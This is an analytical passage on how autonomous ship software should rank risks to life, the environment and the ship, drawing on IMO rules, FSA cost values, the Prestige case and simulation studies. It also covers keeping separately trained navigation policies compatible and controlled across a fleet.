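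None of these rules covers a small risk to a stranger's life set against a large and likely spill.

### The lists in the MASS Code

IMO's MASS Code lists the things to protect in several places but never ranks them, and the lists differ in both contents and order.

| Provision | What to protect, in the code's order |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment (7.1) | People on board, the environment, the autonomous ship |
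| Response in a fallback state (8.4.3) | Human life, other ships, infrastructure, the marine environment |
| Assessment of fallback states (8.4.4) | Human life, the marine environment, other ships, infrastructure |
| System design (9.1) | The autonomous ship, human life, the marine environment, other ships, infrastructure |
| Software (10.3) | Shipping, human life, the marine environment |
| Action to avoid a collision or grounding (16.4.3) | The autonomous ship, other ships, the marine environment |

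One paragraph on fallback states lists the environment last and the next lists it second, so the order evidently carries no meaning. The provision on avoiding action leaves out human life, presumably because its drafters took "other ships" to include the people on them. The provision on risk assessment mentions only people on board. If a ship sails with nobody on board, that list, read literally, includes no people.

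Several of the code's provisions depend on the term "intolerable risk", which it defines as a risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable. A designer cannot calculate anything from that definition. The general benchmark is the level of safety and environmental protection expected of a conventional ship, but there the master ranks life, the environment, the ship and its cargo case by case.

The code does call for one narrower ranking, a predefined scheme for deciding which data a ship sends first when its connection weakens. The order in which a ship tries its fallback states can also imply a ranking of harms. If a ship's record puts "anchor" before "continue slowly" in an area with a gas pipeline, whoever set that order has ranked the ship above the pipeline, perhaps without noticing.

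### Three ways to encode a priority

In an invented case, a ship has lost part of its engine power near a reef, and a small boat with two people in it lies in the deep channel. Option A keeps the ship well away from the boat but carries a 20 per cent chance of running aground and spilling 500 tonnes of oil. The grounding would endanger nobody. Option B keeps the ship in the channel but carries a 1 per cent chance of hitting the boat and killing both people.

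Multiplying each harm by its chance gives the expected harm, which is 100 tonnes of oil and no deaths for A, and 0.02 deaths and no oil for B. Let *L* be the expected deaths and *E* the expected tonnes spilled.

- **Strict order:** choose the option with the lowest *L*, and compare *E* only if two options have the same *L*. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words in the same way, letter by letter.
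- **Weighted sum:** give each death a weight *w* and each tonne a weight *v*, and choose the option with the lowest *wL* + *vE*. A scores 100*v* and B scores 0.02*w*, so B wins whenever *w*/*v* is below 5,000. In other words, the program accepts the risk to the two people if its designers value one life at less than 5,000 tonnes of spilled oil.
- **Hard limits:** reject every option that exceeds a set risk, then choose the best of the rest by some other measure, such as oil spilled, fuel or time.

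| Method | Setting | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strict order | Life before environment | A |
| Weighted sum | One life equals 10,000 tonnes | A |
| Weighted sum | One life equals 1,000 tonnes | B |
| Hard limits | Chance of a death at most 0.1%, then least oil | A |
| Hard limits | Chance of a death at most 2%, then least oil | B |
| Hard limits | Chance of a death at most 0.1% and of a spill at most 10% | Neither |

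Strict order needs no numbers apart from the risks themselves. With the other methods, whoever chooses the settings chooses the outcome.

### What IMO's own values would give

IMO already uses a money value for life, though for another purpose. It uses Formal Safety Assessment (FSA) to decide whether a proposed safety rule is worth the cost. Analysts identify hazards, estimate the risks, list possible measures, compare costs with benefits and make recommendations. The method began with a British proposal in 1993, and IMO approved guidelines for it in 2002, according to IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026). IACS is the International Association of Classification Societies, whose members set technical standards for ships and inspect them. IMO's safety and environment committees have both approved the third and latest revision of the guidelines.

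The guidelines compare measures by two ratios, for which IACS's *Editorial changes to the Revised FSA Guidelines* (2024) gives the formulas:

GCAF = ΔC / ΔR  and  NCAF = (ΔC − ΔB) / ΔR.

Here ΔC is the cost of the measure, ΔR the number of deaths it should prevent, and ΔB the money it should save, for instance on repairs. GCAF and NCAF are the gross and net cost of averting a fatality. A measure is worth adopting if the ratio falls below a set value. This value was US$3 million until the latest revision. Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024) proposed US$8.7 million, calculated from 2019 data. Both figures allow for the injuries that usually accompany deaths, and each is twice the figure for deaths alone.

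A proposal is not the same as the approved text, so the table applies both values to the invented case.

| Value of a life | Expected cost of B | A costs more if a tonne of spilled oil costs over |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $60,000 | $600 |
| $8.7 million | $174,000 | $1,740 |

The 2018 edition of the guidelines gives an example formula for the cost of a spill of *V* tonnes, 42,301 × *V*^0.7233, in 2009 dollars. For 500 tonnes this gives about $3.8 million, or $7,600 a tonne. A's expected cost is then about $758,000, more than four times B's at the higher value of a life and more than 12 times at the lower one. Minimising the weighted sum therefore means choosing B, the option that might kill two people. The designers would have to value a life at more than $38 million for A to have the lower expected cost.

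Many people would find that answer shocking, and there are good reasons not to build it directly into a ship's decision rules. FSA values help regulators decide what all ships of a type should carry, when nobody knows who will benefit. The two people in the boat are identifiable and in view, and they have not agreed to any risk. Germany and IACS wanted the guidelines to state that FSA is a methodology for developing IMO regulations and not in itself a technique for assessing risk. A court would be unlikely to accept the formula as a defence for a master who steered towards the boat.

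The calculation is still useful as a check. Designers who want A in this case will not get it if their planner uses a weighted sum with ordinary cost figures.

### How each method fails

Ranking life strictly first, with no threshold, produces absurd results when the risk to life is tiny. If option A is certain to spill 50,000 tonnes and option B has a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, the program still chooses A. Nearly every manoeuvre among other ships carries some calculable risk to life, so two options will almost never tie on it and the program will almost never compare their effects on the environment or the ship. When the risks to life are nearly equal, errors in estimating them will often decide the choice.

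One possible fix is to ignore small differences, for example by treating two options as equally safe if their chances of a death differ by less than 0.01 percentage points. But this can make the program's preferences circular, so that it prefers option A to B, B to C, and C to A.

| Option | Chance of a death | Expected spill |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0% | 300 tonnes |
| Y | 0.008% | 200 tonnes |
| Z | 0.016% | 100 tonnes |

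Y beats X, because the two count as equally safe and Y spills less. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z, because X is safer by more than the threshold. A program that compares options in pairs could switch from one to another indefinitely, or make a choice that depends on which pair it compared first. It can avoid this by finding the safest option, keeping every option within 0.01 points of it, and choosing the one of those that spills least, which here is Y.

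A weighted sum always produces an answer and responds sensibly to small changes in risk. However, it puts a price on life, and an interested party such as a shipowner can set that price. The owner pays for repairs and delays, but much of the cost of a spill or a death falls on insurers and strangers. Germany and IACS warn of a similar problem in FSA, where people can promote a favoured measure by counting more economic benefits for it than for others. For example, a measure that costs $20 million and should prevent one death fails if the limit is $8.7 million per death prevented. If its supporters claim that it also saves $15 million in repairs, its net cost falls to $5 million and it passes. Germany and IACS therefore recommend looking first at the gross figure, before economic benefits are subtracted.

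Weights can also enter a design unnoticed. The guidelines contain an example table for grading accidents, which puts severe damage to a ship on the same row as one death and the total loss of a ship on the same row as ten deaths. If a designer copied that scale into the invented case, a grounding with severe damage would count as one death. Option A would score 0.2 and option B 0.02, so the program would choose B before it counted any oil. Germany and IACS asked for the word "example" to be bold and underlined so that users would not mistake the table for a standard one. The table is meant to sort hazards for further study, which doesn't require an exact equivalence between ship damage and deaths.

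Hard limits avoid an explicit price, and a regulator can check them one at a time. But a limit on each decision does little to control the total risk. If the limit were a 0.1 per cent chance of a fatal accident, and a ship reached it a thousand times in a year, the chance of at least one such accident would be 63 per cent. The limit therefore has to depend on how often the ship will come close to it, and could perhaps be set as a total for the whole voyage. Sometimes every option breaks a limit, as in the last row of the earlier table, and the program then needs a rule for which limit to relax first.

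A workable design uses all three methods, each for a different job. Hard limits exclude manoeuvres that are too dangerous to people or likely to cause a serious spill. A weighted sum ranks the remaining options, where the stakes are mostly fuel, time and minor damage. If no manoeuvre satisfies every limit, a strict order determines which limit to relax first, and the limit on risk to life is relaxed last. Whichever limit is relaxed, the program should choose the manoeuvre that exceeds it by the least and call a human if there is time.

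### Head-on beside shallow water

The problem of relaxing a limit has arisen in simulations. *COLREG 2* (Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom, 2023), a study for the Swedish maritime research programme Lighthouse, ran collision-avoidance software in simulated head-on meetings beside shallow water. To avoid grounding in one run, the software broke Rule 14, which requires a turn to starboard. In others, it shrank its safety domain, the area around the ship that it tries to keep free of other ships.

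The software therefore put avoiding grounding above Rule 14 in one run and gave up some of its safety margin in others. Each choice can be right, because the immediate danger that justifies a departure under Rule 2 can be grounding, and a domain of fixed size is only a designer's estimate of a comfortable distance.

An invented example shows why the choice matters. Own ship and another ship meet on exactly opposite courses. Own ship's domain has a radius of 0.5 nautical miles, but there are only 0.3 miles of deep water to starboard. It can move 0.3 miles to starboard and accept a smaller domain, or move 0.5 miles to port and break Rule 14. The table gives the distance at which the ships pass.

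| Own ship's move | Other ship holds its course | Other ship moves 0.5 miles to its starboard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 miles to starboard | 0.3 miles | 0.8 miles |
| 0.5 miles to port | 0.5 miles | 0 |

The port turn gives more room only if the other ship does nothing. If the other ship obeys Rule 14, the two ships end up heading towards each other on the same line again. A planner based on velocity obstacles assumes that the other ship does nothing, so it would prefer the port turn unless it had a separate rule against it. When the deep water is too narrow for the full domain, it is usually better to slow down early, then accept a smaller domain, and turn to port only if the ship would otherwise run aground or collide.

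A buyer may not be able to find out a product's order of priorities by reading about it. Wärtsilä, which supplied one of the two programs in the Lighthouse study, did not fully disclose how its program works, for commercial reasons. Weber and colleagues conclude that the effects of tuning such software are basically unknown without in-depth understanding and testing. A supplier should at least state how far the domain may shrink, and the ship should alert its operator and log each reduction. Otherwise a record of "no domain violations" may mean only that the software reduced the domain each time another ship came close.

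### When nobody is on board

Some of the hardest conflicts between priorities disappear when a ship has no crew. A ship with nobody on board can run onto a beach to avoid a ferry, or stay in a storm to shelter a lifeboat, without risking lives on board. The priorities for a manned ship therefore cannot be applied to it unchanged.

Suppose two people are in the water, and a ship's help would raise each one's chance of survival by 30 percentage points, so a rescue attempt would save 0.6 lives on average. The attempt carries a 5 per cent chance of losing the ship and cargo, worth $40 million, so the expected loss of property is $2 million. If the ship carries a crew of 20 and half of them would die if it sank, the expected loss also includes 0.5 lives.

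| People on board | Net lives saved | Value at $3 million each | Value at $8.7 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | $0.3 million | $0.9 million |
| None | 0.6 | $1.8 million | $5.2 million |

By a weighted sum, the manned ship should not attempt the rescue whether a life is valued at $3 million or $8.7 million, and the law would probably excuse its master too, because of the danger to the crew. The empty ship should attempt it if a life is valued at $8.7 million. At $3 million, by the same sum, it should leave two people in the water because the ship is worth slightly more than their improved chance of survival, and few masters would accept that reasoning.

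For this reason, the rescue duty should be a constraint outside the sum. The legal limit on the duty is harder to apply to a ship with nobody on board, where the only danger to consider is to the ship itself. The drafters of article 98 were thinking of manned ships, where losing the ship usually meant losing lives. A designer could reasonably let an empty ship accept much more danger to itself than a manned one, as long as it could still help when it arrived and stay afloat with survivors on board.

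A ship with no crew still puts other people at risk. If it loses power off a rocky coast, a tug crew may have to attach a line in heavy seas, and technicians may have to land on it by helicopter. A planner that counts only people on board would treat these emergencies as posing no risk to life. The MASS Code recognises maintenance workers on board and people in distress as third parties. A designer should include them in the risk assessment, along with salvage crews and the people on nearby ships.

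Before the software floods a compartment with gas or runs the ship aground, it also needs a reliable count of any technicians, survivors and stowaways on board. If the count is uncertain, the software should act as if people are present.

### The Prestige

Designers can rank harms for one ship, but the authorities ashore may rank them differently. On 13 November 2002, the hull of the Prestige, a 26-year-old tanker carrying about 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, failed in a storm off Galicia in north-western Spain. The ship leaked oil and leaned heavily to one side. Helicopters took off 24 of the 27 people on board. The master, Apostolos Mangouras, stayed with two officers and flooded ballast tanks on the opposite side to bring the ship upright. This reduced the danger of capsizing but put more strain on the damaged hull.

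Mangouras and the salvage company wanted a place of refuge, which is sheltered water where the ship would be safer and another tanker could take off the oil. The Spanish authorities refused and ordered the ship away from the coast, and Portugal would not accept it either. On 19 November the ship broke in two and sank about 130 nautical miles offshore. About 63,000 tonnes of oil escaped, and much of it reached the coasts of Spain and France.

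In 2013 a court in A Coruña acquitted Mangouras of an environmental crime but convicted him of disobeying the authorities by delaying the tow. It also acquitted the senior Spanish official on trial over the decision to send the ship out to sea. In 2016 Spain's Supreme Court convicted Mangouras of recklessly damaging the environment and sentenced him to two years in prison. The court's reasons included his decision to take a deteriorated, heavily laden ship through winter seas.

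Everyone involved put the crew's lives first, and most of the crew were safe within hours. The conflict was over where to accept the risk of pollution. Suppose, with invented figures, that sheltering the ship had a 50 per cent chance of spilling 10,000 tonnes in one bay, and keeping it at sea had a 30 per cent chance of spilling 60,000 tonnes along a whole coast. The expected spill is 5,000 tonnes in shelter and 18,000 tonnes at sea. A program that minimises the expected spill would choose the bay, but the people who fish there would send the ship away. Including "the environment" in a list of priorities does not settle whose environment to protect.

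The case also casts doubt on the cost formula, which gives about $125 million for 63,000 tonnes. The Spanish courts later assessed the damage at well over a billion euros. The formula describes an average across many spills and can badly underestimate the worst ones. Germany and IACS likewise proposed telling analysts not to discard catastrophes just because they are extremely rare. A hard limit on the chance of a very large spill is safer than a price per tonne derived from smaller spills.

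An autonomous ship in the same position could calculate the stresses on its hull faster than a master, and no crew would need rescuing. But it still could not enter a bay that the coastal State had closed. UNCLOS allows a State to take proportionate measures beyond its territorial sea against a damaged ship that threatens its coast with major pollution. IMO's 2003 guidelines on places of refuge advise authorities to weigh the risks of shelter against those of staying at sea, but do not oblige them to admit the ship. The operations centre therefore needs contacts with the authorities along the route, and preferably agreed procedures. It also needs a master who can argue for the ship to be admitted, since a court may hold the master criminally responsible for the result.

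### Who should set the ranking

The designer knows best what the software can measure and how it will respond to a limit, but designers sell to owners and have no public authority to decide how much risk a fishing crew should bear. The owner has the clearest conflict of interest. It would be reasonable to let owners adjust the weights for fuel, time and minor damage, and make safety limits stricter than the regulator requires, but not looser.

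Under the MASS Code, the company seeking approval agrees the evaluation criteria with the flag State. The flag State is therefore best placed to approve the numbers for a particular ship, which may differ between a small coaster and a large tanker. But flag States should not each set the whole ranking separately, because an owner can register a ship elsewhere if one State's limits are expensive to meet, and two ships with different priorities may meet in the same narrow channel.

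IMO should set the order of priority and the outer limits. It could state that saving life comes before property and delay, that people on other ships count as much as people on board, and that no weighted score may override the rescue duty. It could also set the highest risk to life that a ship may accept to prevent pollution, and the order in which software may relax its limits. These rules would fit well in the planned mandatory code.

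The main objection is that IMO moves slowly. Its $3 million value for a life came from a paper submitted in 2000. The guidelines present their values as illustrative and provide for annual updates, but in 2024 Germany and IACS were still proposing to replace that figure. Raising it by 5 per cent a year, the approximate rate given in the guidelines, would have tripled it by 2023. The order of priority should rarely need to change, so IMO could put it in the code itself and keep the figures in a separate document with fixed review dates.

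A ranking that the master could not override would conflict with SOLAS regulation 34-1 and with the MASS Code, which calls on companies to maintain the master's overriding authority. The master should therefore see the ranking before accepting command and be able to override it during the voyage. The log should record the software's choice, the master's order and the reason for any difference, so that a court can judge the decision on what the master knew at the time.

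## Keeping the ships of a fleet consistent with one another

A company that has settled the rules, training and priorities for one autonomous ship will want the rest of its fleet to behave consistently. Consistency can mean uniformity or compatibility. Two ships are uniform if they choose the same action in the same situation, within a set tolerance. They are compatible if, when they meet, they pass at a safe distance and neither has to reverse its manoeuvre because of the other's.

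Let π₁(s) and π₂(s) be the actions that the software on ships 1 and 2 would choose in situation s. The ships are uniform if these actions differ by no more than a tolerance, such as 5 degrees of course, in every situation on an agreed list. When the ships meet, each sees the encounter from its own side, so they are in different situations, s₁ and s₂. They are compatible if π₁(s₁) and π₂(s₂) together keep them at least a set distance apart. The ships may be incompatible even if π₁ and π₂ are identical.

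Suppose two ships are approaching the same point at right angles, each 4 nautical miles away and making 15 knots. Both run a program that slows the ship to 10 knots when there is a risk of collision. If only one slows, they pass 1.1 nautical miles apart. If both slow, they still reach the point together, eight minutes later than if neither had slowed. The COLREGs avoid this problem by giving the ships different duties, but only if both programs classify the encounter in the same way and the stand-on vessel keeps its course and speed.

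Sharing one learned policy did not make vessels compatible in Pham and colleagues' Singapore Strait simulator. When every qualifying vessel in four traffic areas had its own copy of the policy, collision rates were generally higher than when a single copy steered one ship among recorded ships. Part of the increase may come from replacing competent crews with an imperfect policy on every ship.

Ships can also be compatible without being uniform. If one company's ships give way 18 minutes before the closest point of approach and another's give way 12 minutes before, they may pass each other safely for years. Compatibility prevents collisions, but uniformity is still useful because it makes ships easier to predict and lets a test of one ship provide evidence about the others.

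### The Lighthouse experiments

The 2023 Lighthouse study by Weber and colleagues, which included the shallow-water runs described earlier, tested how two written algorithms behave with different settings and with each other. Wärtsilä's program, AIM, plans a new route if another ship is due to enter its safety domain within a set TCPA. SEAMADE's program, SHIPMAN, reacts to distance instead. In a crossing, it acts at a range of 30 ship lengths and steers for a point five lengths behind the other ship, or slows down if it has no room to turn. Stand-on ships running SHIPMAN keep their course and speed.

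AIM normally suggests a manoeuvre, which an officer can accept or change. The researchers set it to accept its suggestions automatically, although Wärtsilä was still developing the product and did not intend it for this use. The results are therefore evidence of how such algorithms interact without human involvement, not of how well AIM helps a crew.

In one test, a crossing near Anholt, the team varied only the TCPA trigger, setting it to 18, 12, 6 and 3 minutes, and recorded what AIM suggested for the give-way ship. The suggested manoeuvres differed in type as well as size. An officer on another ship could not have predicted the manoeuvre without knowing the setting. A nearby buoy, which the software had marked as dangerous, probably influenced the suggestions too.

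The team then varied the safety domain in open-sea crossings between a container ship at 20 knots, which had to give way, and a chemical tanker at 14.5 knots. Both ran AIM with a trigger of 12 minutes. The table gives the forward length of each domain and the distance between the ships when they manoeuvred, all in nautical miles.

| Container ship's domain | Tanker's domain | Result |
|---|---|---|
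| 0.37 | 0.39 | Container ship turned at 4.8 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | Container ship turned at 5.4 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | Both ships changed course, at 4.9 and 2.0 |
| 0.37 | 1.0 | Three turns, at 2.9, 1.7 and 0.7 |

In the last run, the container ship was due to pass half a mile ahead of the tanker. Its software kept changing its assessment of whether the tanker was a danger, and eventually turned the ship to starboard. The new course ran through the tanker's larger domain, so the tanker also turned sharply to starboard. The container ship could then move closer to its route while keeping the tanker just outside its own small domain, so it turned back to port. Weber and colleagues describe the container ship as "chasing" the tanker. Each program correctly protected its own ship's domain but didn't account for the other ship's.

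The overtaking runs show most clearly that ships running the same software with the same settings can be incompatible. Both ships ran AIM with its default domain, which is wider to starboard than to port. The overtaking ship therefore tended to pass on the slower ship's starboard side, which kept the slower ship on the narrower side of the overtaking ship's domain. But this put the overtaking ship in the wider half of the slower ship's domain, and the slower ship responded by turning to starboard, towards the overtaking ship. Weber and colleagues suggest that it turned so as to be overtaken on its port side, for the same reason. In further overtaking runs with various settings and angles, the stand-on ship never kept its course and speed.

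Planned routes caused another kind of breach. When a stand-on ship's route included a turn to port, AIM made the turn, which its own display marked as contrary to the COLREGs. All the head-on meetings in open water ended in a lawful and safe passing. The domain is narrower on its port side, which suits ships that pass port to port.

AIM also replanned without a record of the original encounter. In one crossing, the stand-on ship adopted a new route and the give-way ship slowed down to let it pass ahead, which should have resolved the encounter. But the stand-on ship's software compared the traffic only with its new route, detected a conflict with the slowing ship and planned another manoeuvre, which began with a turn to port. The give-way ship then had to manoeuvre again. The ships passed at a safe distance, but other domain settings produced quite different tracks from the same start.

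In another run, one ship's software detected a crossing and planned to pass behind the second ship. The second ship's software detected no encounter, because its planned route avoided all traffic. The second ship then reached a planned turn to port at about the moment the first ship manoeuvred, and both programs had to recalculate. Weber and colleagues warn that such recalculation can loop without finding a solution. They suggest that software might wait while the other ship is turning faster than a set rate, so that it doesn't react to a half-finished manoeuvre.

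### Three ships, and the human tracks

The study also ran three encounters that human navigators had already handled in an earlier Lighthouse project.

| Encounter | Duties | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Anholt | Ship 2 gives way to ship 1, and both give way to ship 3 | Little room to starboard for ship 1 |
| Fehmarn | Ship 1 overtakes ship 2, and both give way to ship 3 | A prohibited military area to starboard |
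| Halland | Ship 1 overtakes ship 3 and meets ship 2 head-on, and ship 3 gives way to ship 2 | Little room to the east |

At Halland, ship 3 should hold its course for the ship behind it and also keep clear of the ship ahead. When AIM ran on all three ships, with triggers of 12 or 18 minutes and forward domains of about a third of a mile or a full mile, some of the tracks were erratic. Human navigators produced orderly tracks, although they had their own habits and may have read the COLREGs differently. Weber and colleagues leave open whether this was because the navigators shared an understanding of the rules or adapted better to one another.

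The team then mixed the two programs at Halland, running all six mixed assignments of the programs to the three ships with two sets of AIM domains. With AIM's default domains, the mixed ships produced orderly tracks that resembled the human ones. Whether the ships all used one maker's software therefore did not by itself determine whether their tracks were orderly, and the settings mattered at least as much.

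However, orderly tracks are not necessarily safe. The default domain extends only 0.18 nautical miles, about 330 metres, to the container ship's port side. The researchers also judged the three-ship tracks by eye, without a score for compliance or risk. They tried few settings, all in calm weather with no current and almost perfect position data. None of the software used a learned policy. Rough weather and poor data would probably have made the ships less predictable, but a program designed for automatic use might have done better.

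### What learning adds

A written algorithm with fixed settings behaves the same way wherever it is installed. Training a learned policy involves chance, for example in the network's starting values and the order of the training encounters, so two training runs with the same code and data can produce different policies.

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, measured this variation in a policy for testing ships. The policy steers two ships to cause a collision with a third, whose collision-avoidance software is under test. Across five training runs with identical settings, it succeeded in 58 to 71 of 100 traffic cases. A version with a memory of earlier observations varied less, succeeding in 64 to 69. Policies with similar scores can also act differently. In one traffic case, the versions with and without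 a memory used different ships to cause the collision. The average score of a policy for steering an autonomous ship would likewise not show which way the ship turns.

The same study shows how closely a learned policy can depend on the behaviour of the ships it trained with. The version that caused collisions in 68 cases caused 19 when the researchers made the ship under test turn to port instead of starboard. After further training in which each behaviour appeared half the time, it caused 55. This policy was trained to cause collisions, but one trained to avoid them could come to depend on the ships it trains with in the same way.

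Retraining ships on local data would make them behave differently from one another. Suppose two identical ships continue to learn, one in a crowded strait and the other on the open ocean. The first learns to give way eight minutes before the closest point of approach. The second learns that other ships have normally turned by 12 minutes before it, and that as the stand-on vessel it should act at ten if they have not. Each habit works where the ship learned it, but when the two meet with the strait ship required to give way, the ocean ship manoeuvres at ten minutes and the strait ship still turns at eight.

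Ships with identical software can still act differently if their sensors differ. Weber and colleagues point out that the COLREGs depend on a ship's heading and its speed through the water, but AIS broadcasts its course and speed over the ground. Suppose two ships steer due north and due south towards each other at 10 knots, in a 3-knot current setting east. Their headings make this a head-on meeting, in which both should turn to starboard. However, their courses over the ground are 33 degrees away from opposite, which is more than any of the head-on limits described earlier. Software on the northbound ship that used ground courses would place the other ship 17 degrees to port, classify the meeting as a crossing and stand on.

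Radar also has limited accuracy. The performance standard for automatic radar plotting requires the closest point of approach (CPA) to be accurate to within 0.3 nautical miles, with 95 per cent probability. If the true CPA is 0.5 miles, radars that meet this standard could give two ships with 0.5-mile domains different answers about whether there is any danger.

The same rudder order turns a small container ship sooner than a loaded tanker, so the tanker's software may have to send its order earlier to produce the same visible result. A fleet manager should therefore measure consistency by what another crew would observe, such as the direction, timing and size of the course change, rather than by the order sent to the rudder.

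### Pairing policies that never trained together

Developers often train policies for several agents by self-play, where each policy practises with copies of itself. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) explains that such policies may settle on arbitrary conventions that an unfamiliar partner does not share. For example, one training run might teach ships in a head-on meeting to move half a mile to starboard, and another to move half a mile to port. Two ships from the same run would pass a mile apart, but ships from different runs would still be heading straight for each other.

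The COLREGs prevent this clash, but they leave other choices open, such as when a stand-on vessel may act or which of three ships slows down. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that policies trained with the same algorithm may fail to cooperate even if they differ only in their random seed, the number that initializes the randomness in training.

The standard test is cross-play, which pairs policies from separate training runs. The scores form a table in which Xᵢⱼ is the score when policy i is paired with policy j, and the diagonal gives each policy's score with a copy of itself. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses such a table to find compatible conventions, whose policies score well together. It also allows for adaptive policies that can follow more than one convention, depending on the partner. A fleet manager could use the same table with passing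 distance or the number of breaches as the score.

Some studies have found little loss in performance when separately trained policies interact. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained five driving policies separately and tested all 25 pairings. Success and realism were nearly the same when a policy was paired with a different one as when it was paired with a copy of itself. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to ships, because lanes and kerbs leave drivers few choices, while two ships on the open sea can turn either way, slow down or wait.

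Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, asked whether policies still cooperate if different programmers write the training code. They used Other-Play, a training method designed to discourage arbitrary conventions, and a cooperative game called Yokai. They created 22 versions of the code and trained eight policies with each, then discarded 11 versions whose policies did badly even with their own training partners. Among the remaining 11, pairs of policies from different runs of the same version averaged 4.89, and pairs from different versions averaged 4.85.

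If this result carries over to ships, makers could write their own software and still produce compatible policies, provided they agreed on a suitable training method. But the result covers one game and one method, and the researchers imitated independent makers by changing details of the code. Real makers would differ much more, and some would use written algorithms instead of learned policies.

*IoT-Enabled Autonomous Maritime Navigation in Smart Ports* (2026) trained ships together from the start. The ships learned one shared policy in stages, from light traffic to simulated encounters of up to 12 vessels against 12 in Rotterdam, with narrow channels, wind and waves. They turned early and kept apart, so a shared policy can work well if it is trained in conditions like those it will meet. The study does not show how these ships would deal with one from another supplier.

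A written convention could coordinate separately made policies without joint training. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), language models write policies in separate runs that share only a document. A critic that, like the writer, doesn't know the partner's policy checks each policy against the document. The document has to be specific enough for independent critics to approve policies that fit together. The COLREGs are the equivalent document for ships, but their phrase "ample time" would be too vague to meet that standard.

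### Controlling versions and updates

A fleet operator cannot replace the software on every ship at once, because ships are at sea and surveys take time. For weeks or months, ships running the old version will meet ships running the new one. A workable control procedure has five parts.

1. **Freeze the policy in service.** The ship records data for later training, but its policy doesn't change during the voyage.
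2. **Register what each ship runs.** The record covers the software version, the policy's numerical values, the settings, the sensors and the model of the ship's handling. Two ships with the same version and different safety domains get different entries.
3. **Rerun a fixed set of encounters before each update.** The set includes past accidents, near misses and encounters that earlier versions handled badly.
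4. **Test the new version with every version still in service.**
5. **Release it in stages**, with the previous version ready for reinstallation.

In the rerun, the team should check for collisions and also compare how the new and old versions behave. If the new version passes on a different side, the team should always have to explain why, even if the average passing distance has improved. Smaller changes could be allowed within tolerances, such as one minute in the time of a turn or 10 degrees in its size.

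A fixed set of encounters is not enough, because developers gradually adapt their software to it. A stress test can also become outdated, as in the experiment by Sitorus and colleagues. When the ship under test began turning to port, the old stress test found far fewer collisions, but after retraining it again found them in more than half of the cases. A developer who saw only the first result might have concluded that the new version was safer. The team should therefore search for new failures in each version as well as repeat the old encounters.

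With n versions in service, there are n(n + 1)/2 possible pairs of versions and n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 possible groups of three, including those in which ships run the same version.

| Versions in service | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 8 | 36 | 120 |
| 20 | 210 | 1,540 |

These figures are minimums, because in a crossing the team has to test each mixed pair twice, with each version once as the give-way vessel. Four versions then need 16 tests instead of ten. If three ships all have different duties, as at Halland, four versions need 64 tests instead of 20. With 100 such encounters in the fixed set, that makes 6,400 runs. A fast simulator could do them, but a bridge simulator running in real time would take 3,200 hours if each run lasted half an hour. If each of the four versions also has two domain settings, they count as eight versions. The simplest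 remedy is to limit the number of versions in service, for example by withdrawing the oldest before releasing another.

Staged release finds only fairly common faults. Suppose that a new version mishandles one encounter in 1,000, and each ship has 20 encounters a day. A 30-day trial on one ship has only a 45 per cent chance of revealing the fault. A trial on ten ships raises the chance above 99 per cent, but puts the faulty version on all ten. The new version could first run on every ship without steering, so that engineers can compare its proposed manoeuvres with those of the version in control. This would reveal disagreements without risk, but not how other ships would have responded to the new version's manoeuvres.

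Ships should switch versions in port. A ship that switched during an encounter could lose its record of which ship had to give way, and then behave like the ships in the Lighthouse runs that replanned without memory.

### Learning aboard, ashore or across the fleet

A fleet with a frozen policy can still learn, but somebody decides when new experience changes a ship's conduct. The options differ mainly in where training happens and how many versions of the policy result.

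| Method | Where training happens | What leaves the ship | Versions in a fleet of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard learning | On each ship | Nothing | Up to 20 |
| Pooled retraining | Ashore, on all ships' data | Recordings | 1 after a full release |
| Federated learning | On each ship, then combined ashore | Changes to the policy | 1 after a full release |

Onboard learning adapts fastest to a ship's own hull and waters, and needs no connection. But it could soon produce 20 different policies that keep changing, with 210 pairs to test. It suits functions that other ships do not have to predict, such as adjusting the engine to save fuel, but is a poor choice for collision avoidance.

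Pooled retraining puts every recording in one place, so the developers can find a rare encounter, correct a wrong label and ask a master what happened. But ships must send their recordings over a good connection or transfer them in port, and competing shipowners may not want to share them.

Federated learning addresses that reluctance. Each ship trains a copy of the policy on its own data and sends only the changed numerical values ashore. A common way to combine them is a weighted average,

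w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ),

where wᵢ stands for the values from ship i and nᵢ for the amount of data behind them. All the ships then receive the same new policy. The weakness is that nobody ashore sees the encounters. A ship with a faulty radar can spoil the average, and if 15 of the 20 ships work in one strait, the policy will mainly suit that strait. Averaging the values of two networks also does not average their behaviour, so the combined policy may be worse than either. It needs the same tests as any other update.

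Pooled retraining is the best default for collision avoidance because the developers can inspect the recordings the policy learned from. If owners refuse to share their recordings, federated learning is a reasonable second choice.

Local differences can go into registered settings that depend on the place instead of the ship. Every ship in a strait would then use the strait's safety domain, wherever it had sailed before. The software could avoid a mismatch at the boundary by choosing the settings for the position where the ships are due to pass each other, which both ships can calculate.

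### When every ship makes the same mistake

The strongest objection to uniformity is that ships with the same version of a set of written rules or a learned policy share its errors. If a satellite fault or a chart update triggered one of those errors, the ships could all fail on the same day, with too few tugs and remote operators to help them.

Uniformity also weakens a safeguard in the COLREGs, which let the stand-on vessel act if the give-way vessel does not. Suppose each ship's software fails to detect one dangerous crossing in 1,000. Both ships miss the danger in one crossing in a million if their failures are independent, but in one in 1,000 if they always fail in the same crossings, which is no better than having one ship able to act.

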